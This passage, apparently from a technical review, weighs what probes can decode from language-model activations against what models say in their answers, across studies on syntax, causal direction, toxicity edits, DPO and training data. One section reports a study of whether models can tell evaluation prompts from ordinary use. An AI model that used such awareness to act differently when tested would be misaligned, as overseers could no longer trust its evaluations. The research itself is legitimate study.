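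*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that the effect of model size on a test of syntax depended on the sentence. It used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German to test whether models can tell who leaves in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Picking the nearest name works for "told" but not for "promised". The average gap for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models was 0.32 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.19 at 1.7 billion and 0.21 at 14 billion. When the 14-billion-parameter model had to choose between two paraphrases, its gap was only 0.04 for verbs like "told" but 0.42 for verbs like "promised".

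Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested whether 11 models from three families can tell prompts that come from a test from prompts that come from ordinary use. Manek reports AUROC for the probes and accuracy for the answers, which are different scales. If the probe's scores for both kinds of prompt follow normal distributions with equal spread, and both kinds are equally common, the best accuracy the probe can reach is

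accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here are seven of the models with the conversion applied.

| Model | AUROC | Equivalent accuracy | Answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
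| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.69 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

As model size increases, the gap between the probe and the model's own answers rises and then falls in Qwen, and goes from negative to positive in Gemma. Even the converted figures favour the probe somewhat, because Manek reports results from the layer that did best on the test items.

### What the labels teach the probe

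The main objection to all these comparisons is that the probes get more labelled examples than the models. The experimenters collected up to 15,000 labelled pairs per relation for the geometry probes. Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 requests and gave the models four. In the main comparisons of the other studies, the models got no labelled examples. A probe can use its labels to learn the experimenters' definitions, the format of the questions or accidental regularities in the data, so it can outperform the model without detecting anything that the model encodes but fails to express.

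Some labels in the study of requests are conventions, so their definitions matter. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user clearly wants to book one. The prompt included this rule, and Llama's gap was only 1.2 points on the label it governs. The gap was 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information. That boundary is vaguer because it depends on what a model can be expected to know already, so 1,600 examples may help more there.

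Choo and colleagues trained three text-only classifiers on the same requests to test how well the labels can be predicted without a language model's activations. These scored 83 to 86%, compared with 54 to 69% for the models' own statements. For Llama, the best classifier accounts for 17.9 of the 26.0 points between the probe and the model's own statements. This classifier only counts words and letter sequences, so its higher accuracy isn't evidence of knowledge it can't express. The activations are needed for at most the other 8 points.

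The probes had a larger advantage over these classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer. The probes scored 58 to 62% and the best classifier scored 39%. This is better evidence that the activations contain something beyond the wording. But the paper doesn't report how often the models' own answers were right on these requests, so we can't compare them with the probes.

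In the syntax study, some of the probes had learned which verb goes with which answer. Lu and colleagues checked this by testing each probe on verbs that were not in its training data. For verbs like "promised", probe accuracy in the six smaller models fell from 0.61–0.92 to 0.08–0.50, where chance is 0.50. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 0.6B had the study's largest gap between probe and answers, with its probe scoring 0.90 and its answers to direct questions scoring 0.25. On unseen verbs, the same kind of probe scored 0.47, which cuts the gap from 0.65 to 0.22. Only the 14-billion-parameter model's probe remained accurate, falling from 0.99 to 0.97.

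The causal-direction probes seem better protected, because Ding and Zhang trained them only on questions that agree with common sense and tested them on questions that contradict it. However, they concede that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe may recognize the format. They therefore put more weight on a stricter set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On those items, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B was always right, but so were the model's Yes/No answers, which leaves no gap to explain. (A smaller test of causal wording on the same model still showed one.)

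The stricter items also produced a case where the model did much better than the probe. When the experimenters left two of the six item types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 0.08, while the model's answers were still all correct. A probe's score is therefore not an upper limit on what the model can do.

### How the experimenters ask

Some of the gap arises because the model has a harder task than the probe. In the mythology study, the model has to name, for example, a Finnish forest spirit, while the probe only has to recognize a name such as Mielikki as Finnish. A person might also recognize the name without being able to recall it. Spelling makes the probe's task easier still, since a classifier given only the letters of the names scored 0.60.

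Chelombitko and colleagues therefore added the multiple-choice test, in which the ten options are the names that fill the same role in the ten cultures. Averaged over the 18 models, the probe scored 0.79, multiple choice 0.67 and free answers 0.26. Multiple choice shrinks the gap between the probe and the model's answers from 0.53 to 0.12, and in five models the gap reverses. Gemma 4 31B picked the right name 95% of the time, while its probe scored 0.69. With multiple choice, scale does close the gap in several families. Chelombitko and colleagues still conclude that generation suppresses knowledge that the models have, because free answers are so much worse than multiple choice. But people also find it harder to recall a name than to pick it from a list, so the difference can be explained without a special mechanism that suppresses knowledge.

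The answer format made an even larger difference to the causal questions. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26% of the time on ordinary Yes/No questions and 99% of the time when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as lettered options. Spelling out both directions in the prompt seems to matter. A gap of at least 0.595 remained when Yes and No were replaced with True and False, or with a lettered version of the same choice, so the letters alone don't explain the improvement.

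The order of the answer options can also matter. In the syntax study's paraphrase format, the model chose between options (A) and (B). When Lu and colleagues presented both orders and averaged the results, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the format, compared with 0.79 in the main results. Its gap fell from 0.21 to less than 0.09. Another scoring method, which did not average over both orders, gave an accuracy of 0.71, so this model's gap can be small or large depending on a choice that has little to do with syntax. The smallest instruction-tuned model stayed near chance even when results were averaged over both orders.

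A model may also favor one answer regardless of the question. In the geometry study, Mistral had the largest gap between the probe and the model's own answers, and it chose "Coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs, almost regardless of the drawing. A model that always gives the same one of eight equally common answers has an accuracy of 12.5%. Its F1 score is 0.22 for that answer and 0 for the other seven, so its macro-F1 is 0.028, the same as Mistral's.

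Calibration is meant to correct such preferences. The experimenter measures how strongly the model favours each answer when the prompt contains no real question, then subtracts that from its scores on the real ones. In the geometry study, calibration raised the scores of the models' answers from between 0.03 and 0.34 to between 0.14 and 0.38, which left them 0.35 to 0.56 below the probes. Adding four solved examples to the prompt helped Qwen2.5 3B even less, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.14 and leaving a gap of 0.55. This is a weak test of what examples can do, because four examples can't cover all eight relations.

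Replies that a scoring program can't read cause a different problem. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC of Manek's 11 models, 0.873, but its answers are at chance, with an accuracy of 0.508. That accuracy covers only the 60% of replies that contained one of the expected words, because Manek left out the rest, so right answers make up 30% of all items. Depending on how the model would have classified the other 40% in a readable format, its real accuracy could be anywhere from 30 to 70%, and the gap from 0.09 to 0.49. A better method is to compare the probabilities the model gives the permitted answers, as Liang and colleagues did, because it produces an answer for every item.

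### Reading the output layer directly

Some researchers avoid both labels and answer formats by applying the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. They multiply h(l) by the unembedding matrix W, usually after normalization, and check whether the right answer gets a higher score than the wrong one. This method requires no training, so the objection about unequal supervision does not apply.

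Lu and colleagues did this at every layer and reported the best result.

| Model | Answers | Output layer applied early | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, tuned | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
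| Gemma 4 E4B, tuned | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The method leaves between 0 and 0.23 of the gap. Lu and colleagues take the ordering of the three columns as evidence that the information gets lost at the output. But with 48 sentences, a rise of 0.1 amounts to about five sentences, and picking the best of many layers could produce some of that rise by chance.

In the study of causal direction, the same method recovered almost nothing, with the output layer scoring 0.50 to 0.58 when applied to the layers where the probes did well. In the mythology study, the right name first appeared as the top prediction in the last 12% of the layers. A low score is hard to interpret, however, because training fits W only to the last layer's activations. An earlier layer could contain the answer in a form that W can't decode, or in a form that the rest of the network never uses.

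### The same labels for the model

The most direct way to answer the objection about supervision is to train the model on the labels too. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs, 50 for each relation. They used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They used the same pairs to train a probe on the unchanged model's activations and a classifier that received only the geometric data.

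| Model | Answers before | Answers after fine-tuning | Probe | Geometric data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.680 | 0.627 | 0.475 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.129 | 0.699 | 0.624 | 0.475 |

When the three models are fine-tuned on the same examples as their probes, their answers beat the probes by 0.03 to 0.08. Probes trained on the full dataset are only 0.02 to 0.05 ahead of the fine-tuned models' answers. The original gaps of about 0.6 still apply to the models without fine-tuning.

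Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so it may have taught the models to work out the relations, rather than only to state answers they already had. The unchanged activations clearly help, since the probe on them scores well above the classifier given only the geometric data. But the probe is itself a new output layer, trained with 400 labels. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing the activations before and after fine-tuning, which could show whether the models learned to report the relations or to represent them differently.

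## Interventions on activations and training

In the geometry study, fine-tuning changed both the models' activations and their answers, so it is hard to tell what the models could already use beforehand. An intervention is more selective because the researcher alters one thing, such as a direction in the activations, a layer, some weights or part of the training data, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the property. For toxicity, edits close to the output work fairly reliably, but edits to the early layers, where probes score highest, have given contradictory results.

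### Removing a direction

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can decode from its activations. They removed a property such as part of speech from the activations and measured the effect on BERT's performance. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with the size of that effect.

To remove a single direction r, scaled to length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of each activation vector x that lies along it:

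x′ = x − (r · x) r

In the four-text example used earlier to explain linear probes, the insults were at (2, 1) and (4, 3), the harmless texts were at (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the probe's weights pointed along (1, −1). Removing that direction moves (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) and the other two texts to (3.5, 3.5), so no classifier can tell the insults from the harmless texts. In a real model, several directions usually carry the property, so one has to keep training new probes and removing their directions until a new probe does no better than chance.

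Almost any damage to the activations changes the output somewhat, so researchers usually remove the same number of random directions as a control and check whether the effect is similar. This control is rather lenient, because a random direction accounts for only about 1/4,096 of the squared length of a 4,096-entry vector, while a probe's direction may account for much more. A fairer control is a random change of the same size as the one being tested.

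### Skipping layers in OLMo

Waldis and colleagues used a blunter method to test whether encoding the prompt's toxicity makes a model's output less toxic. They skipped layers 2 to 10 of the base model OLMo, one at a time, and measured EMT, which rose by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7. The increase reached 16.0 for profanity but was minor for threat. They conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity causes the model to write less toxic text.

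The paper gives no unit for these increases. Its tables report EMT on a scale from 0 to 1, where an increase of 2.0 is impossible, so the figures must be either hundredths of that scale or percentage changes. If they are hundredths, the average increase would raise OLMo's EMT on toxic prompts from 0.58 to 0.60, and skipping layer 7 would raise it to 0.64. If they are percentages, the results would be 0.59 and 0.62. These changes are small compared with the effect of instruction tuning, which lowers the same figure by 0.16. Storing OLMo's weights with fewer bits also changes EMT by up to 0.01.

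Skipping layer l sets both of its additions to zero, so that h(l) = h(l − 1). This removes everything the layer contributes, including whatever it does for grammar and topic, and gives the next layer an input unlike those it received in training. It may still remove very little information about toxicity, because h(l − 1) contains what the earlier layers computed, and probes already do well at layer 1. Waldis and colleagues report no probe scores for the shortened model, so we don't know whether toxicity became harder to decode.

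EMT is the highest of 25 scores, so it could also rise because the outputs became more varied in toxicity, without the model becoming more toxic on average. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the highest of 25 would be about 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. An increase of 0.01 in the standard deviation would then raise EMT by about 0.02, as much as the average effect of skipping a layer.

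A better test would remove only the toxicity directions from layer 7 onwards, confirm that probes fail at all later layers, and compare the resulting EMT with the EMT after random changes of the same size. A simpler check would be to skip layers outside the range from 2 to 10, since toxicity is harder to decode from those layers. If that raised EMT just as much, toxicity information would explain little of the increase.

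### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made more targeted changes to GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers. The feed-forward network in each layer consists of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v:

feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the activation x (g is a fixed nonlinear function), and the value is the vector the neuron then adds to the activation. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the vector makes more probable.

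Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer to recognize toxic comments, then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe's weights. One of these neurons, in layer 19, promotes swear words, another in the same layer promotes sexual terms, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Different kinds of toxicity therefore have at least partly separate neurons.

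The experimenters next had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts known to lead to extremely toxic text, and subtracted a vector from its last layer's activations as it wrote. The table also includes a version of GPT-2 that they trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to be less toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
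|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's weights | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the value vector of one neuron in layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| DPO training | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a vector at the last layer works much like a word filter. Only normalization and the unembedding matrix come afterwards, so removing a vector that promotes swear words directly lowers their logits. The experiment confirms that these vectors promote toxic words, but it provides little evidence about how earlier layers use information about toxicity.

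### What DPO changes

DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. With p for the model's probability of a continuation and p₀ for the original model's, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how much a change in the probabilities counts. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.63 once the preferred continuation has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable.

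Lee and colleagues needed only about 6,000 pairs of continuations. They generated the rejected ones by steering GPT-2 towards toxicity with the same probe they had used to find the toxic neurons. Training more than halved toxicity but barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors stayed the same. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which now pointed away from the keys of the toxic neurons, so these neurons activated less. Multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by 10 in the trained model raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

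Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons instead of removing them. The reversal shows that the neurons still work. But amplifying neurons that promote swear words would presumably make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, so the reversal doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested that claim on several models. In each original model, the experimenters set the activations of 256 toxic neurons to their post-DPO values. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of DPO's effect must involve other neurons.

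### Recognizing toxic text and writing it

The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24, whereas Waldis and colleagues' probe scores peak in the first third of the layers. The two results are compatible, since a probe can detect toxicity in the prompt in layers well before any that make a toxic next word more probable.

The search for toxic neurons also favours later layers. Lee and colleagues trained their probe only on the last layer and looked for value vectors that resembled the probe. A neuron in layer 3 could respond strongly to insults and still go unnoticed if the unembedding matrix did not map its value vector to meaningful tokens. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) shows how much the results of this mapping depend on depth. In GPT-2, the top toxic directions of layers 13 and 14 map to swear words. The one for layer 0 maps to apparently unrelated tokens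 such as "Painter" and "proper", and those for the last two layers map mostly to single letters and function words.

An earlier paper, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), argues that the toxic directions are nevertheless shared across all layers, because adding a toxic direction from layer 14 to the average activation at layer 1 or layer 24 gives toxic tokens the highest logits. This is weak evidence, because it would happen with almost any starting activation. Ignoring normalization, adding α times a direction d to an activation x gives the logits Wx + αWd. If α is large enough, the tokens with the largest values in Wd will have the highest logits, whatever layer x comes from. In the GPT-2 version of this experiment in *Projecting Out the Malice*, α was 100.

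*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removed toxic directions at different depths in Mistral-7B and found that edits to early and middle layers barely changed toxicity. The paper infers that these layers have only a weak and indirect influence on harmful output. Later layers may instead rebuild the information from whatever the edit left in place. Either way, the result fits poorly with the claim by Waldis and colleagues that toxicity information in the early layers restrains the output, because removing that information should then have made Mistral noticeably more toxic.

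### Edits to layers and weights

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* introduces Meow2X, a method that finds the layers whose activations differ most between toxic and neutral texts and scales down their outputs. In Qwen 2.5, these are mainly early feed-forward layers. The paper reports that toxicity fell by an average of 25% across its models. So weakening early layers reduced toxicity in Qwen, although skipping them increased it in OLMo.

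The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the classifier and whether the models were instruction-tuned. The main results of both lack a comparison with randomly chosen layers, so both effects could come from general damage to the models. Such damage can be severe. In one setting, full suppression raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B from 13 to 135.

The paper's other method, TRNE, permanently edits a weight matrix W:

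W′ = W − α δ μᵀ / ‖μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation on toxic texts, δ is the difference between that average and the average on neutral texts, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edit subtracts α δ (μ · x) / ‖μ‖² from the matrix's output. The paper says neutral inputs pass through unchanged because they are orthogonal to μ, but this is unlikely because activations on toxic and neutral texts have much in common. If the average were (10, 1) for toxic texts and (10, 0) for neutral ones, a typical neutral text would receive 99% of the correction applied to a typical toxic one.

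The table shows the share of outputs that the safety classifier PolyGuard considered unsafe before and after edits to the feed-forward layers.

| Model | Unsafe outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, strongest edit | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

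In the last row, Llama no longer writes coherent text, so the classifier flags none of it as unsafe. The strongest edit also badly degraded Gemma's text, but the toxicity rate measured by PolyGuard rose by 21 percentage points. A toxicity score therefore can't be interpreted without a check on fluency.

These percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 outputs per setting. If so, the reduction for TinyLlama is almost five standard errors, but the one for Gemma is only about one. These rows are also a selection from many settings. The unedited Llama has an unsafe share of 37.8% in one row and 39.8% in another, so differences of a few points may be noise.

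### Editing only the output

Single neurons seem to be poor indicators of toxicity. In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues measured how well individual neurons distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones in four models, including Llama 3.1. On English comments, the average AUROC was 0.547 for single neurons, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.633 for whole layers. The difference is 8.7 percentage points, but the paper reports it as 15.84 points, which is the relative increase in percent. On Chinese comments, the averages were 0.569 for neurons and 0.610 for layers.

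Shaik and colleagues argue that earlier interventions failed to separate neurons that detect toxicity from neurons that generate it. Suppressing both damages the model's ability to recognize toxic text and its general language ability. Their method, EigenShift, edits the unembedding matrix instead of the layers. It uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into directions, each with its own strength, and then weakens the directions along which the activations that produce toxic tokens differ most from those that produce other tokens.

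They report that this lowers toxicity by 58% with a "minimal change in perplexity" of 3.62. That change looks larger when compared with the original perplexity, which can be estimated from the score they use to combine the two measures. The score is the harmonic mean of T and 1/(1 + P), where T is the relative reduction in toxicity and P is the relative increase in perplexity. Their score of 60.37% and T = 0.58 imply that P is about 0.59. If all these figures describe the same model, its perplexity rose from roughly 6 to 10.

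EigenShift changes only the step after the last layer, so the edited model computes exactly the same activations as the original on any given text. A probe for the toxicity of prompts would have the same score before and after the edit, although the edited model writes text that is far less toxic. Two models can therefore differ greatly in EMT even if they encode their prompts identically.

### When removing a direction changes behaviour

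For some properties, removing a single direction changes almost all of a model's answers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for a direction whose removal makes a model answer "No" to true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". In three Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models, removing one direction flipped 98.6% to 100% of the correct answers. The most effective directions were about 60 to 75% of the way through the layers.

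These success rates are high partly because the search optimized the direction to flip the answers. They show that such a direction exists, but not that the model normally relies on it to represent truth.

Toxicity may be harder to remove in this way. A yes-or-no answer is a single token, while toxicity can appear in many words and in forms as different as threats and swear words. The 128 value vectors in GPT-2 also point in several distinct directions, so removing one direction may leave others that still produce toxic text.

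Removing a direction may change nothing because the model wasn't showing the behaviour in the first place. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm directed at themselves, removed the relevant directions from 25 models and found no change in behaviour in 24 of them. The paper notes that the models had shown no distress on neutral prompts beforehand. The remaining model responded to some hostile messages as if they were jokes in 26 of 100 outputs when two target directions were removed, but in none when a random direction was removed as a control.

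A test that removes toxicity directions needs prompts on which the unaltered model writes toxic text fairly often. Such prompts are easy to find for base models but harder to find for instruction-tuned ones.

### Training with and without 4chan

Changing the training data is another way to test the link between encoding and behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained two models at each share.

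Li and colleagues then trained probes on individual attention heads to classify texts from ToxiGen. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the average probe accuracy by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and more heads reached especially high accuracy. They steered the models by shifting the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a prompt that asked for respectful text. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means a worse language model.

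| Detoxification | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 (2.60) | 46.1 (2.62) |
| Prompt | 31.0 (2.62) | 24.8 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 24.8 (2.63) | 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20.4 (2.72) | 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13.3 (2.88) | 7.1 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 (2.68) | 25.8 (2.71) |
| DPO | 29.7 (2.71) | 13.0 (2.73) |

The model trained on 4chan text is the more toxic of the two without detoxification, but the less toxic after every kind of detoxification. Better encoding of toxicity can therefore accompany more or less toxic output, depending on whether something makes the model use that information to avoid toxic text. This is consistent with the pattern that tuned models encode prompt toxicity strongly and write mild text, but not with the broader claim that models are less toxic whenever they encode more about the prompt's toxicity.

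Some of the 4chan model's advantage disappears at similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 and toxicity of 14.3, while the clean model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88 and slightly lower toxicity, 13.3. On ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan model is still much less toxic in the same comparison (8.2 against 19.8). The DPO result is more convincing because toxicity is less than half as high at almost the same loss.

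Li and colleagues explain the advantage by entanglement. A model that rarely sees toxic text may encode toxicity along a direction it shares with other features, so steering against toxicity would also damage those features. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. In a toy transformer with 12 features and activation vectors of only 4 entries, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as they added training data for it. They didn't measure entanglement in OLMo, and their evidence there is the improvement in probe accuracy.

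That improvement averages only about one percentage point, which seems small next to the difference after DPO. The 4chan text may have helped in other ways, such as by exposing the model to slang and arguments. Training another model on the same amount of harmless forum text would help separate the effect of toxicity from that of informal writing. The amount of toxic text also matters, since toxicity after DPO was 13.0 with 10% 4chan text and 13.2 with 15%, but 16.0 with 20%.

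### Checkpoints and detoxified models

Waldis and colleagues also tracked toxicity and its encoding at six intermediate checkpoints in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Both were close to their final levels by 100,000 steps. From then until 500,000 steps, probe scores mainly became more consistent. Because both measures changed so early, and the only checkpoint before 100,000 steps was at 5,000, these checkpoints can't show whether a change in one caused the change in the other. A useful follow-up would need many more checkpoints between 5,000 and 100,000 steps.

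They also compared models before and after DPO, using existing detoxified versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere that was already instruction-tuned. All three became less toxic after DPO, but toxicity also became harder to decode in every layer and every probe set-up, particularly in the upper layers. Instruction tuning had also lowered toxicity, but it made prompt toxicity easier to decode. A negative correlation between how strongly models encode toxicity and how toxic their output is, across base and instruction-tuned models, therefore doesn't hold for every way of making a model less toxic.

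Probes for the number of words in the prompt also did much worse after DPO, so the drop in probe scores wasn't specific to toxicity. Waldis and colleagues conclude that DPO affects the activations well beyond the property it targets. But the drop could also come from how they trained the probes, which all used the same learning rate and number of passes. If DPO changed the scale of the activations, those settings might suit the new activations less well and lower every probe score. Standardizing the activations and tuning the probes separately for each model would test this.

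The result is compatible with the finding that DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights, because Lee and colleagues also found that small changes to many weights produced a consistent shift in the activations. They didn't compare probe scores before and after DPO, so we don't know whether GPT-2 lost information in the same way.

### Effects in more than one family

DPO can also make information unrelated to toxicity harder to decode, though not in every model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods of preference training to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, and used probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the answers harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. KTO and GRPO made them easier to distinguish, and PPO and SimPO had little effect. Differences in probe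 scores between tuned models from different developers therefore partly reflect the developers' choice of training method.

DPO lowered both toxicity and probe scores in Llama and Aya. EigenShift had the best combined score for toxicity and fluency in Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 XL, but not in MPT-7B. The layers that matter most for toxicity seem to differ between models, since the gradient-based search in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and late ones in Llama 3.2.

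The layer-skipping, checkpoint and 4chan results come from OLMo, and the experiment that reversed DPO by amplifying seven neurons comes from GPT-2. None of these studies made the same edit in several model families and measured how well probes decoded toxicity before and after, so we can't tell whether removing toxicity information has a larger effect in families that encode it more strongly.

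## Controls for confounds between model families

Suppose a researcher probes Llama, OLMo and Qwen for toxicity, removes the same information from each, and finds the largest effect in Llama. Llama may rely on that information more than the others do, but the result could also come from her test texts, the particular models she chose, or how she prompted them and sampled their outputs.

### What the texts reveal without the model

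A text-only baseline is a classifier trained without activations. It measures how well topic, length and vocabulary alone predict the label. In Choo and colleagues' study of user requests, the best text-only baseline scored 86%, while the probes on all four model families scored at least 92.5%.

This baseline is the same for every family, so subtracting it can't change their order. Comparing families on texts that mislead the baseline is more informative. On that study's 220 misleading requests, Qwen's probe moved from joint last to first, with 62.3% against 60.9% for Gemma's. But each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

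A researcher can also build the texts so that the obvious shortcuts fail. Choo and colleagues wrote 210 scenarios, each with one request for every combination of labels, so that recognizing the scenario doesn't help predict the labels. They also kept each scenario's requests in the same part of the data. For toxicity, the equivalent is a pair of comments on the same topic, one with an insult and one without. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026), which compares 12 models from five families, uses sentence pairs matched for length in tokens. A pair that matches in Llama's tokenizer may not match in Qwen's, so the researcher has to check the lengths for every family.

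Probes trained on matched pairs can still use whatever differs within a pair as a shortcut. Lu and colleagues changed only the verb between matched sentences, and most of their probes learned which verb goes with which answer. A toxicity study with matched pairs should therefore test its probes on insults absent from the training data.

Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score by fitting noise. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps the two labels in a random half of the pairs, reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and repeats this many times. Like the shuffled toxicity scores of Waldis and colleagues, this control doesn't reveal shortcuts such as a memorized list of insults.

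### A probe on a model that did not write the answers

Some properties of a prompt, such as the ambiguity studied in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, are hard to capture in a text-only baseline. The experimenter gave 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, to Llama 3.3 70B. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and answered in the rest. A probe on its activations at the last token of the prompt predicted whether it would ask or answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.866.

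The probe might only have detected that some requests were vague. To check, the experimenter trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not written any of the responses. This second probe predicted the larger model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, so about 60% of the first probe's advantage over chance can be obtained without the model that wrote the responses. A shuffled-label test would not have revealed this, since the second probe would presumably have passed it too.

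The remaining difference of 0.146 is harder to interpret. It shows that the 70B model's activations contain more information about its behaviour than the small model's do, but the extra information may not be a decision to ask. A limitation acknowledged in the paper is that the larger model may encode the prompt in more detail. Its activation vectors are also four times as wide, and the experimenter could choose from more layers. With only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.03 to 0.26, assuming the two probes' errors are independent.

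A more capable model that behaves differently would be a better control than the 1B model. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, asked for clarification on only 4 of the same 100 requests. If a probe on its activations also predicted Llama's questions with accuracy near 0.87, the information would have to come from the requests. Lower accuracy would be better evidence of something specific to Llama.

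The paper's strongest evidence comes from interventions. When the experimenter added a vector for asking questions to the 70B model's activations, the model asked clarifying questions on 86% of 50 test requests, up from 40%. Removing the direction from every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction barely changed the number.

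### Related models

Model families usually differ in several ways at once. Llama 3 has a different tokenizer from Llama 2, much more training data, different tuning and a later release date, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Models that share an ancestor also tend to share features that are unrelated to each other. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports that linguists increasingly include the family tree in their statistics, including how much each language has changed since it split off.

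Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, estimate such a tree for language models from their outputs. They cut off lines of mathematics or code partway through and have each model continue them many times. With p(a) and q(a) for the shares of two models' continuations that begin with token a, the similarity is

S = Σ p(a) q(a) / √(Σ p(a)² · Σ q(a)²)

where the sums cover all prompts. Suppose there is one prompt, which one model continues with "2" three times out of four and otherwise with "4", while the other model does the reverse. Then S = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. Identical shares would give 1. If the models have different tokenizers, Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters instead of the first token.

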